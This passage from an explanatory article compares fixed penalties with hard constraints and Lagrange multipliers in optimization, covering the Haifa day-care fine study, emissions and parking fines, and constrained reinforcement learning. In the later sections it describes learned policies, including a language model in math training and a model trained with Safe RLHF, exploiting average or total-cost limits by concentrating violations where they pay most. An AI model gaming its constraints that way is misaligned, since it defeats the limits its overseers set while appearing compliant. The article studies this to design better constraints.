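where e is a limit between 0 and 1. Take e = 0.5. The objective falls as x rises, so the solution is the largest x that the constraint allows, π/6, where cos x is about 0.866. The weighted sum is cos x + c·sin x. Its graph bends downwards over the whole interval, like an arch, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the search goes to π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, it goes to 0, which satisfies the constraint with far more slack than necessary and has the worst objective value in the interval. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No coefficient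 gives π/6, not even the Lagrange multiplier, which is about 0.577.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalties, which are zero unless the constraint is violated, from their criticism. This difference changes the result in the same example. With the penalty c·max(0, sin x − 0.5), the score on the feasible side is just cos x, which falls until π/6. Beyond π/6 the score is again concave, so its minimum there is either 0.866 at π/6 or 0.5c at π/2. Any c above 1.732 therefore gives the correct solution.

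That threshold is three times the multiplier because the violation that gains the most is at the far end, not near the solution. With c = 1, a search that moves in small steps from the feasible side stops at π/6 and appears to respect the limit. A search that can jump to π/2 scores 0.5 there and breaks the limit by the largest possible amount.

### Finding a usable coefficient

Even if a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. The constraint limited the network's density, the share of its connections that remain active, to at most 50 percent. They trained the network with a very low coefficient and with a high one, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the density was within one percentage point of 50.

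| Training run | Coefficient | Density reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven complete training runs, which is inconvenient for a small network and very expensive for a large one. The final network also exceeded the limit by half a percentage point and passed only because of the tolerance. The experiment is weaker evidence that a poor coefficient harms performance. Ramirez and colleagues write that the extra sparsity in the run with a coefficient of 1 reduced performance, but that run's accuracy on the training data was 99.97 percent, compared with 99.99 percent for the final run.

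The penalty did more harm in a second experiment, where a simple classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 percent to one of two classes. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 coefficients from 0 to 100. At a coefficient of 1, the average was 54 percent. At the next value, 2.15, the average was 75 percent, and accuracy had fallen from 99.5 to 74 percent. They concede that a finer sweep may well find a coefficient between those two that hits the target. Multipliers that adjust during training reached the target for most of the settings they tried. Part of the difficulty is that the weighted sum keeps rewarding a higher probability after the average has passed 70 percent.

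Ramirez and colleagues give several reasons why penalty coefficients are hard to choose. The objective and the constraint may have different units, so a coefficient means little on its own. Its effect is often nonlinear, and a value that works for one network may fail on another. With several constraints, the user must choose all the coefficients together. By contrast, a limit such as 50 percent density means the same thing for any network.

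Their other objection is about accountability. A team can relax a constraint only by changing the stated limit, which anyone reading the specification can see. In a weighted sum, the team can get the same result by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. For example, a team required to keep the difference in a classifier's treatment of two groups at zero could lower the coefficient on that difference, accept a small difference in return for accuracy, and then report only the accuracy.

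Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a team can measure and publish the difference under either method, so the argument concerns what a formulation makes easy to overlook. It applies partly to the classical penalties they exempt. In the small problem, lowering c from 2.5 to 1.5 moves the solution to x = 1.25, even though the formula still contains the limit x ≤ 1.

They also concede that penalties suit preferences, such as quantities without a clear threshold that people want to discourage or trade off. The driving system with the huge collision penalty also has a penalty of 4 for each lane change. Nobody wants to forbid lane changes, and a car that changes lanes to save enough time is doing what its designers intended. The penalty fully specifies what they want, so there is no separate limit for the search to get around.

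### Coefficients that change during the search

Researchers in evolutionary computation have tried to avoid choosing a single penalty coefficient, but their methods introduce other parameters to choose. Coello Coello describes a static scheme by Homaifar and colleagues in which the user divides violations of each constraint into levels and sets higher coefficients for larger violations. With six constraints and two levels each, the scheme needs 30 parameters.

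Dynamic schemes raise the penalty coefficient during the search, so that the population can explore infeasible regions early but has to leave them later. Joines and Houck used the coefficient (C·t)^α, where t is the generation number, C is 0.5 and α is 1 or 2. By generation 100, the coefficient is 50 with α = 1 and 2,500 with α = 2. The results were very sensitive to such choices. Coello Coello reports that in other researchers' tests the method usually converged either to an infeasible solution or to a feasible one far from the best. Related schemes use the cooling schedule of simulated annealing, a search method that becomes less likely to accept bad candidates as a "temperature" falls. The user has to choose the starting and final temperatures and the cooling rate, and the results depend heavily on them.

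Adaptive schemes use feedback from the search. One by Smith and Tate, which Coit and Smith later refined, multiplies the penalty by the gap between the best feasible objective value so far and the best value of any candidate, feasible or not. That gap estimates the gain from violation, so the penalty grows with the estimated gain. If the objective in the small problem becomes five times as large, so does the gap, and the solution stays the same. If the search discovers the candidate z, the gap rises to 11 and the penalty rises with it. The user must still decide how close to the limit counts as nearly feasible. Also, if the best candidate found so far is feasible, the gap is zero and infeasible candidates receive no penalty in that generation.

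Crossley and Williams compared a constant penalty coefficient with five changing ones on four engineering problems. The changing coefficients did better overall, but the best choice depended on the problem. Two decades after Coello Coello's survey, *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) still listed parameter setting as a main criticism of both static and adaptive penalties.

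A scheme by Bean and Hadj-Alouane adjusts the coefficient using only the feasibility of the best candidate in each of the last k generations. It divides the coefficient by one factor if all of those candidates were feasible and multiplies it by another if all were infeasible. The user chooses k and both factors. Because the scheme penalizes the square of each inequality violation, the minimum in the small problem is always slightly over the limit. If the search were precise enough to find that minimum every time, the scheme would keep raising the coefficient, and the violation would shrink without ever reaching zero.

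## Fines treated as prices by people and firms

A penalty in a search changes only the score of a violation, but a fine can also change what people believe about the rule, and it may then have the opposite of its intended effect. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which found that parents at day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, picked up their children late more often after the centers began fining them for it.

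### The day-care study

The ten centers in the study were private and had about 35 children each. Parents paid 1,400 new Israeli shekels (NIS) a month, about $380 at the time. Their contract specified that the center closed at four in the afternoon but did not specify what would happen if they came late. When they did, a teacher stayed with the child, and parents rarely came after half past four.

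For the first four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only recorded late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centers chosen at random posted a notice announcing a fine of NIS 10 per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The owner added the fines to the monthly bill, and the teachers who stayed late got none of the money. The other four centers had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centers canceled the fine without giving a reason, and the researchers kept recording late arrivals until week 20.

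| Late arrivals per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center 3 (fined) | 8.5 | 16.8 | 22 |
| Center 6 (fined) | 6.25 | 13.1 | 12 |
| Average of the six fined centers | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Average of the four other centers | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.25 |

At the centers that introduced the fine, lateness rose from roughly one pickup in 20 to one in 10, but the increase took a few weeks. In the first week of the fine, the six centers averaged 6.5 late arrivals, slightly fewer than before, so the fine would have seemed to be working. The average then climbed to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 in the next three weeks.

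Ten centers is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Late arrivals rose by more than five a week in every fined center and by less than one in every other center. If the fine had no effect, six centers chosen at random to be fined would have a 1 in 210 chance of being exactly the six with the largest increases.

The fine was low compared with others in Israel, where illegal parking cost NIS 75 and running a red light NIS 1,000. A babysitter earned NIS 15 to 20 an hour, so a parent who came half an hour late paid about as much as a babysitter would have charged. The fine was also the same whether a parent was ten minutes late or thirty. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They mention that many American day-care centers charge a substantial fee proportional to the delay and seem to have few late parents, although they did not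 measure this.

### Why a fine might increase lateness

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that parents learned from the fine the worst that could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming late is worth NIS 20 to a parent, who also fears a 1 percent chance that the center will expel the child. If expulsion would cost the family NIS 5,000, the expected cost of coming late is NIS 50, so the parent comes on time. If the center then announces a fine of NIS 10 and the parent concludes that it will do nothing harsher, the expected cost drops to NIS 10, so the parent comes late.

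"A Fine Is a Price" models the day-care center as a game with two types of owner. A severe owner can expel a child, while a mild one can only impose a fine. Parents don't know which type they face, so they keep their lateness just low enough that neither type finds it worthwhile to act. An owner who introduces a fine reveals that she is mild, and parents who value being late more than the fine then come as late as they like. Canceling the fine doesn't make them uncertain again, which would explain why lateness stayed high after week 16. In this account, parents respond to incentives as standard economics predicts, and lateness rose because the fine reduced the penalty they expected.

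The other explanation is that the fine turned a favor into a purchase. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher who stayed late as a generous person they shouldn't take advantage of. Once lateness had a price, they could buy as much of it as they wanted without guilt. This doesn't explain the last four weeks, when the fine was gone and parents might have seen the teacher's time as a favor again. Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm to cover this, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and concede that their account needs three norms to explain three facts.

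They find some support for it in another experiment, in which people answered 50 IQ test questions for a flat fee. One group was also promised NIS 0.10 for each correct answer, and it did worse than a group told nothing about extra money. Mentioning a tiny payment seems to have changed how people saw the task.

Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data can't rule out either explanation, and the two call for different remedies. If parents come late because they no longer fear expulsion, a believable threat to expel after the fifth late pickup should get them to arrive on time again, even with the fine still in place. If they come late because they feel they have paid for the service, the manager has to raise the price or somehow restore the sense that staying late with their children is a favor.

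### How well the finding holds up

Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* has data on 11 centers, seven of them fined, which is one more center than in the published paper. The averages for the other ten match the published figures. The extra center was fined and had 35 children, and parents there were late 6.25 times a week before the fine, 6.3 times during it and 5 times afterwards. Gneezy and Rustichini report in both versions that the study began with 12 centers, but they excluded one for incomplete records in the draft and two in the published paper. With the extra center included, the average for fined centers rises from 7.75 to 14.9 instead of from 8 to 16.4, so lateness still nearly doubles on average, although it barely changed at that center during the fine.

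In remarks quoted on Econlib in 2005, the Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein wrote that nobody had tried to check the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. He was criticizing the procedure, which doesn't establish that the numbers were wrong. He also blamed behavioral economists for publicizing the paper without examining it critically. He quoted one summary that described the fine as rising with every minute of delay, though it was flat.

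Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with changes Rubinstein had suggested. Most notably, the managers agreed to let him call them and ask about the study. It again involved ten centers, six of which charged a fine of NIS 10 per delay, and ran for 18 weeks. Lateness stayed level in the centers without a fine. In the centers with one, it rose during the fine and, unlike in the first study, was significantly higher after the fine ended than during it.

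The follow-up study also recorded each family separately. Families who were often late before the fine tended to remain so, and their lateness increased more than that of other families. This would be expected if the fine let the parents who gained most from late pickups take more of them, but it fits either explanation. The follow-up is only a short summary, and it is inconsistent about whether the fine began in the fourth or fifth week. The same two researchers conducted it, so it isn't an independent replication.

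An independent test, *Is a fine still a price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020), had a different result. The researchers described a similar day-care center to people recruited online and asked them how they would behave. A second survey asked about reporting income for tax, an example Gneezy and Rustichini had raised. In both surveys, fines reduced the violations people expected to commit, and the effect disappeared when the fines ended. The researchers found very little sign that fines weakened social motives, and no consistent sign that they changed people's concerns about unstated consequences.

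Surveys are weak evidence of what parents do at pickup time, because respondents had no teacher waiting for them and no history with the center, and both explanations depend on that relationship between parents and the center. Still, the surveys are a reason not to generalize from Haifa. The field studies show that a small fine can backfire where goodwill or an unstated threat had restrained people, but not that fines usually backfire.

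### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which someone pays to do something permitted, from a sanction, which is a harm the law imposes for doing something forbidden. Both can be a bill for the same amount, but they serve different purposes. This distinction helps explain what went wrong for the day-care managers.

A price should match the cost the behavior imposes on others. If a late pickup costs the center NIS 30 in wages and inconvenience, a charge of NIS 30 leaves the decision to the parents. Parents who gain more than that from coming late will do so, and the center loses nothing. A sanction is meant to make compliance the better choice for nearly everyone, so it has to exceed what people gain from breaking the rule, regardless of how much harm the violation does.

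People respond differently to a change in a price than to a change in a sanction. A small increase in a price reduces the behavior a little, because some people were only just willing to pay. With a sanction, the cost to the violator jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. If the jump is large, most people stay on the permitted side, and making it 10 percent larger or smaller changes little.

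Cooter therefore advises lawmakers to use prices when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the behavior is desirable, and sanctions when they know what people should do but can't accurately measure the harm of doing otherwise. An error in a price directly causes too much or too little of the behavior, while a large sanction can be far from the right amount and still deter people.

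The fine that the Haifa managers charged resembled a price. It was close to the market rate for babysitting and appeared on the same monthly bill as the fees for ordinary care. Unlike many sanctions, it didn't increase for repeat offenders. To forbid lateness, a center would have needed a much larger charge or a consequence that parents couldn't pay to avoid.

### Firms that budget for violations

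Companies have less reason than parents to feel guilty about a fine, and they are better at calculating whether it is worth paying. A delivery van might cost $50 an hour to run and make ten stops a day. If finding a legal parking space takes 15 minutes at each stop, parking legally costs $125 a day. If double-parking saves all that time and leads to a $65 ticket at one stop in ten, it costs an average of $65 a day. These numbers are invented, but any company with similar ones will treat the tickets as a business expense.

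Under New York City's Stipulated Fine Program, companies with delivery fleets give up the right to contest parking tickets and in return pay a preset, often reduced amount for each type of violation. The city avoids many hearings, and the companies get a predictable cost. The program is good evidence that large fleets expect to keep getting tickets, but it doesn't show how much their illegal parking would change if fines were higher or lower.

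Lawmakers sometimes let firms pay instead of meeting an environmental requirement. Britain's Renewables Obligation, which began in 2002, required electricity suppliers to get a rising share of their power from renewable sources and to prove it with certificates. A supplier short of certificates could pay a buy-out price, initially £30 for each missing megawatt-hour. In the first two years, suppliers covered little more than half of the obligation with certificates and paid for the rest, as the law allowed. There weren't enough wind farms and other renewable plants to meet the target, and the buy-out price capped the cost of the policy by letting suppliers fall short of it.

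Under the European Union's Emissions Trading Directive, a company that emits more carbon dioxide than its allowances cover must pay a penalty, set at €100 per excess tonne from 2008, and surrender the missing allowances the following year. If an allowance costs €60, a company that is one tonne short pays €100 and still has to obtain the allowance later. Even a company that can easily afford the penalty therefore cannot use it to buy extra emissions, whereas paying the British buy-out settled the obligation for good.

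### When the fine is unlikely to be paid

A fine deters only if the violator expects to pay it. In the day-care study, parents knew the center would notice every late pickup. For most offenses, the expected charge is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, and that chance can depend on the fine.

In their 1998 draft, Gneezy and Rustichini describe an argument by the political scientist George Tsebelis that a higher fine can leave the rate of offending unchanged. Suppose a driver gains $20 from speeding and the fine is $200. The driver is indifferent between speeding and not speeding when the police check 10 percent of the time. If the fine doubles to $400, the driver is indifferent when they check 5 percent of the time. The rate of speeding at which the police are indifferent between checking and not checking depends on what a check costs them and what they gain from catching someone.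 Neither has changed, so in equilibrium drivers speed as often as before and the police check half as often.

Other researchers have challenged the argument, which depends on police acting only in their own interest. Still, it identifies an assumption behind penalties in a search, which is that the checker examines every candidate regardless of the size of the penalty. Human enforcers may check less when they think the penalty is enough to deter people.

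Until 2002, diplomatic immunity allowed diplomats at the United Nations in New York to ignore parking tickets. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007) that they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets between late 1997 and the end of 2002. Diplomats from countries that rank as more corrupt in surveys had significantly more of them, while some countries' diplomats had none. Since all of them could park illegally for free, the differences came from what they thought acceptable.

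In late 2002, New York City gained the power to take away the diplomatic license plates of cars with more than three unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by almost 98 percent. Raising the fines would have done little, since diplomats weren't paying them, but they couldn't avoid losing their plates by ignoring another bill.

The fall is measured in unpaid tickets, so part of it may come from diplomats who kept parking illegally but started to pay. For them, the threat would have turned an uncollectable fine into an ordinary price. The city also gained other powers at the same time, including the right to have unpaid fines deducted from American aid to the diplomat's country, so the threat to the plates may not explain the whole fall.

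### Parents and optimizers

The day-care result doesn't carry over directly to a search with a penalty in its objective. Raising the penalty in such a search never increases the violation at the exact minimum, and removing it restores the original optimum. In Haifa, introducing the fine increased late pickups, and removing it didn't bring them back down.

The reason is that something other than a charge restrained the parents before the fine, whether consideration for the teacher or fear of what the center might do. From the first step, an optimizer compares the gain from a violation with the penalty, which the parents seem to have done only after a few weeks of fines. The centers averaged about eight late arrivals a week when they had no stated penalty, whereas a search with no penalty and no other constraint has nothing to limit its violations.

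## Multipliers that rise until the limit is met

With a fixed penalty, someone has to choose the rate before knowing how much a violation can gain. The Lagrangian method instead adjusts the rate, called the Lagrange multiplier λ, during the search. The multiplier starts low, usually at zero, rises while the search exceeds the limit, and falls when there is slack, though never below zero. If it settles, it does so at the shadow price, which nobody has to know beforehand.

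### Raising the price step by step

The method alternates between two operations:

1. Choose x to minimize f(x) + λ·g(x) at the current λ.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η·g(x)).

The dual step size η determines how strongly λ responds to a violation. Optimization theorists call the update to λ "dual ascent." Ramirez and colleagues point out that setting η to zero turns the method back into a weighted sum with a fixed coefficient.

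In the small problem, minimizing (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the best x for a given λ is 2 − λ/2. With λ starting at zero and η = 1, the search goes as follows.

| Round | λ | x | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The excess halves in every round, so λ approaches 2 and x approaches 1. Every x along the way breaks the limit, so a search that stops early returns an infeasible candidate. This does little harm if the rounds take place inside a computer and someone checks the final answer, but a robot that learns by acting breaks the limit in the physical world while it learns.

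The method adapts when violations become more profitable. If the objective is five times as large, the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches the new shadow price of 10. With η = 1, however, the excess shrinks by only a tenth per update, so it takes 44 updates instead of 7 to fall below 0.01.

### Overshooting and two remedies

The multiplier λ is a running total of past violations, scaled by η. It keeps rising until the violation ends, so it can be at its highest just as the search returns to the limit. The search then moves further inside the limit until enough slack has brought λ down. With η = 3 in the small problem, x goes 2, 0.5, 1.25, 0.875 and gradually settles at 1. With η = 4, x alternates between 2 and 0 forever.

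Training a neural network adds to the delay, because the network takes small steps and doesn't fully adjust to each new λ. In reinforcement learning, *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how the resulting policy is unsafe while the multiplier is low and too cautious once it has grown large.

One remedy is to adjust the multiplier with a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. It responds to both the accumulated violation and the current one. The response to the current violation is an extra term in the multiplier, proportional to the violation's size. This term shrinks as the violation does, so the multiplier is already falling when the search reaches the limit.

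The other remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, combines the multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Near the limit in the small problem, the search minimizes

(x − 2)² + λ(x − 1) + (ρ/2)(x − 1)²,

and λ then rises by ρ(x − 1). With ρ = 8, x goes 1.2, 1.04, 1.008. The quadratic penalty alone would leave x at 1.2 permanently, and a plain multiplier with a step size of 8 would jump between 2 and −2. Together they approach the limit quickly, without the enormous coefficient that a quadratic penalty needs on its own.

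Ramirez and colleagues cite a proof that the two remedies are equivalent. They tried PI control on the cosine problem, where no fixed weight gives the right answer, and it found the correct solution at every limit they tested. Plain dual ascent either oscillated or got stuck at one end of the interval. However, PI control worked only when the damping was strong enough, so it adds a setting to choose.

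That setting can matter a lot, as the candidate z from earlier shows, with its violation of 1 and objective value of −10. With a plain multiplier, z has the best score until λ reaches about 6.3. Above that, the best choice is x = −1.16, which has so much slack that λ falls again. With small updates, the search keeps switching between the two and picks z in about 68 percent of rounds. The average excess over the rounds is zero, but the search never picks x = 1.

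In the augmented Lagrangian with λ at the correct value of 2, z scores −8 + ρ/2 and x = 1 scores 1, so x = 1 scores better than z only if ρ is above 18. As with a fixed penalty, the user needs a coefficient large enough to outweigh the violation that improves the objective most among those the search can reach.

Belouadah and colleagues add a correction only while the policy exceeds the limit and scale it according to how steeply the cost changes. If a violation of 2 shrinks by 4 for each unit of change in the policy, half a unit removes it, but if it shrinks by only 0.5, removing it takes four units. A uniform correction would overshoot in the first case and be slow in the second. They report that their method recovers from violations faster than earlier multiplier and penalty methods on simulated navigation and locomotion tasks.

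### Tuning a step size instead of a penalty

With a multiplier, the user still has to choose a number, the dual step size. Ramirez and colleagues used the classifier with the 70 percent target to test whether the step size is easier to get right than a penalty coefficient. None of their 20 fixed coefficients had come within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the same 20 values did when used as dual step sizes.

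The successful step sizes ran from 0.00215 to 100, and nearly all of them ended with the same multiplier, about 1.83. Of the five that failed, one was zero, so the multiplier couldn't change. The other four were too small for the multiplier to rise far enough in 10,000 iterations. At a step size of 0.001, for example, the multiplier had reached 1.63 and the average probability was about 60 percent.

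The multiplier reached 84 percent accuracy at the target, compared with 74 percent for the closest fixed coefficient. This comparison overstates the multiplier's benefit a little, because the fixed coefficient overshot the target. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, since each class had half of the 400 data points. Several of the successful multiplier runs ended slightly below the limit, at 69.93 to 69.99 percent. They approached it from the infeasible side, as x did in the small problem, and counted as successes because they were within the tolerance.

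Updating the multiplier made each run 5.2 percent slower in this experiment and 1.6 percent slower for the network with a limit on its density. Each run of the density-limited network took about eight minutes, so the seven runs needed to find a fixed coefficient took almost an hour. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work in which a multiplier met the same limit in one run.

Training a large network usually means estimating the constraint from small batches of data, so the multiplier follows a noisy signal and may never settle. A model that meets its limit on the training data can also exceed it on new data, though so can a model trained with a fixed penalty.

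### Limits on an average

In reinforcement learning, the usual setting for multipliers is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual model of reinforcement learning. It assumes that the probabilities of the next reward and the next situation, or state, depend only on the current state and the policy's action. The constrained version adds a cost at each step and a limit d on the expected total cost:

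maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and E is the average over everything random. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later steps less weight. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary learning problem with the reward r − λc. The learner raises λ when the average cost of recent episodes is above d.

Because the limit applies to an average, the policy can concentrate its violations where they gain the most. Suppose a delivery drone may enter restricted airspace on one flight in a hundred, on average. The shortcut saves a minute on 99 of every 100 flights and an hour on the other. Taking it at random on 1 percent of flights would save about one second per flight. Taking it only when it saves an hour uses the same allowance but saves 36 seconds per flight. Any multiplier between 1 and 60 minutes per violation produces this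 behavior.

If the shortcuts that save an hour cross an airport's approach path, the drone meets its limit while committing all its violations in the most dangerous place. More search power makes this worse, because a better policy more reliably identifies the flights where a violation saves the most time. The average stays at one in a hundred, so monitoring only the average would not reveal the problem.

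In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) make the related criticism that the best policy under an average limit may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. For instance, a policy with a cost of 0 in 95 percent of episodes and 500 in the other 5 percent satisfies an average limit of 25.

They propose limiting the expected excess, the average of max(0, cost − 25), so that low-cost episodes can't offset high-cost ones. The policy in this example has an expected excess of 23.75 and clearly fails. In a simulated car-navigation task, their learner with an ordinary limit on average cost kept its mean just below the limit but often exceeded the limit in single episodes, sometimes by more than double. With a limit on the excess instead, it had almost no expected excess and earned only slightly less reward.

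An excess can't be negative, so if its limit were exactly zero, the multiplier attached to it could never fall. Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance, which lets the multiplier come down again.

### Equal totals with different worst moments

Limiting the excess per episode still ignores how the cost is distributed within an episode. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) show why this matters with two two-step sequences, under the rule that the average cost so far may never exceed 1.

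| Sequence | Costs | Average after step 1 | Average after step 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | Slightly above 1 |

Only the shortcut breaks the rule, but both sequences have a total cost of 2. A penalty of λ per unit of cost therefore lowers both scores by 2λ, and the shortcut still scores slightly higher than the faithful sequence however large the multiplier λ becomes.

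The example comes from language-model training, where a small model learns to solve math problems with help from a larger one. The small model is rewarded for a correct final answer, and each piece of its text gets a score that is higher the less likely the text is under the larger model. In one solution, a model trained only on the reward calculated 4.7619 and then rounded it to the correct answer, 5. If the penalty applies to the total score, a model can offset such a leap by surrounding it with text to which the larger model assigns a high probability.

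The running-average rule prevents a solution from offsetting a leap with low-cost steps afterwards, but it still allows low-cost steps beforehand to offset one. After 99 steps with zero cost, a single step with a cost of 100 brings the running average to exactly 1. Zimmer and colleagues prove a bound showing that the largest cost the rule permits at a step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far.

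### Budgets within each episode

A policy can't keep to a budget in every episode unless its actions can depend on how much of the budget is left. A robot with 20 units left can take a shortcut that uses 5, but with 2 units left it should take the long way from the same place. State-augmentation methods therefore add the remaining budget to the state that the policy observes.

Zimmer and colleagues describe Sauté, a 2022 method of this kind. The budget starts at d and shrinks by the cost of each step. The policy earns its normal reward while the budget is at or above zero, and −n once it is below zero, where n is much larger than any reward. As n grows without bound, the best policy stays within the budget in practically every episode, provided some policy can.

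With any finite n, this is again a fixed penalty, so risking a violation can still earn more than playing safe. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and n is 20, the values that Zimmer and colleagues used in their method. An attempt that has a 4 percent chance of breaking the budget and otherwise always succeeds earns 0.16 on average, more than a safe attempt that earns nothing.

Tracking the budget lets the user change it after training. Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave a single trained policy different budgets and found that its reward rose with the budget. An operator can plot reward against budget to estimate how much reward a looser limit would add, in effect a shadow price, before deciding whether to grant it.

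### Multipliers in language-model training

Safe RLHF, a 2024 method, trains a language model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harmful content, which it enforces with a multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues cite it as an example of multipliers working at large scale. The limit applies to an average over responses, so the model can still produce harmful responses where they add the most to helpfulness, as with the drone.

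Zimmer and colleagues consider multipliers unstable and too computationally demanding for large language models. In their method, a solution receives a penalty of −20 as soon as its running average exceeds the limit. The method needs no separate budget counter, because the language model's input already includes all the text it has written, which determines how much of the budget is left. The smaller model can therefore work without the larger one after training.

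They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems and tested it on variations of such problems.

| Training method | Correct final answers | Solutions within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 76.2% | 1.0% |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.001 | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.01 | 70.7% | 83.8% |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.1 | 66.7% | 84.3% |
| Limit on the running average | 76.1% | 83.9% |

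Training with a limit on the running average lost almost no accuracy, while every fixed penalty that kept most solutions within the limit lost at least five percentage points. Nearly all of the model's solutions met the limit in training, but about one in six broke it in the test. The test used a stricter limit than this model's training did, but that doesn't explain the gap, because a model trained on the stricter limit met it in only 60 percent of these test solutions.

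Zimmer and colleagues compared their method only with fixed penalties, so their experiment doesn't settle whether adjusting multipliers are impractical at this scale. Ramirez and colleagues measured low overhead, but on much smaller networks. The counterexample with two sequences is stronger evidence because it applies to any charge on total cost, at any scale.

### Two comparisons in building control

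Two studies from November 2026 compared these methods on heating and cooling systems, which must keep rooms within a comfortable temperature range at low cost. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) used the simulator from a competition that scores controllers on a weighted sum of discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions.

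They began with model predictive control, which uses a model of the building to predict the effects of possible actions and then picks the cheapest. A hard version considered only actions predicted to keep every room in range. If no action qualified, it minimized the violation first and the cost second. Soft versions instead added a fixed penalty to the cost for each unit of predicted deviation.

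| Version | Score in 30 training scenarios | Score in 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty rate 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty rate 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty rate 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty rate 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A designer who tuned the rate on the training scenarios would have chosen 10,000, which was 3.9 percent worse than the hard limit in the unseen buildings. A rate of 3,000 looked only slightly worse in training but nearly quintupled the score in the unseen buildings. The optimizer was equally strong in both cases, but the shadow price of comfort changed because it varies with the building and the climate.

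A soft limit can do better when comfort counts for little in the score. The competition's score gives comfort a weight of 0.6, and Chen and colleagues estimated the shadow price at about 0.15 in the same units. When they rescored the training runs with a weight below 0.15, a soft limit with a suitable rate did up to 28 percent better, because keeping every room in range loses more on the rest of the score than it gains in comfort.

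They then trained neural-network controllers with the competition's fixed penalty, with a multiplier, or with projection, which replaces each action with the nearest one that a model predicts will keep the room in range. The table gives average losses per step, in thousandths, for four combinations of building and climate held out from training.

| Method | Discomfort after 50,000 steps | Discomfort after 1.2 million | Discomfort after 3 million | Total loss after 3 million |
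|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 10.1 | 21.2 | 47.1 |
| Multiplier | 21.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 28.0 |
| Projection | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 57.2 |

The fixed penalty was about four times the estimated shadow price, so the exact minimum of the penalized objective would have kept the rooms comfortable. The learner never got near that minimum. Chen and colleagues suspect that the penalty signal was too weak, because all rooms shared a single reward. A rising multiplier amplifies the signal, which would explain why the learner that used one did better.

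The multiplier method ended with the lowest total loss but didn't meet its discomfort limit of 0.3 thousandths. The multiplier was still rising when training stopped, at 61 in one run and 50 in the other. Discomfort during training fell below the limit only when the simulated building was almost empty. Projection kept discomfort lowest throughout, but its energy use and emissions rose late in training, and Chen and colleagues couldn't identify why. The later results come from only two runs per method. On the competition's hidden buildings, the hard version of model predictive control scored 0.0119, about a third of the multiplier method's 0.0354.

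In the other study, *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and no cooling. They trained two kinds of learner, SAC and DDPG, each with a range of fixed penalties and with a multiplier. For the multipliers, the violation limit was exactly zero and the maximum value was 100. Each test lasted 14 days. Violations are in kelvin-hours, so one degree outside the range for one hour counts as 1.

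| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, penalty 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC, multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, penalty 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, penalty 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| DDPG, multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| Predictive control, penalty 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive control, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |

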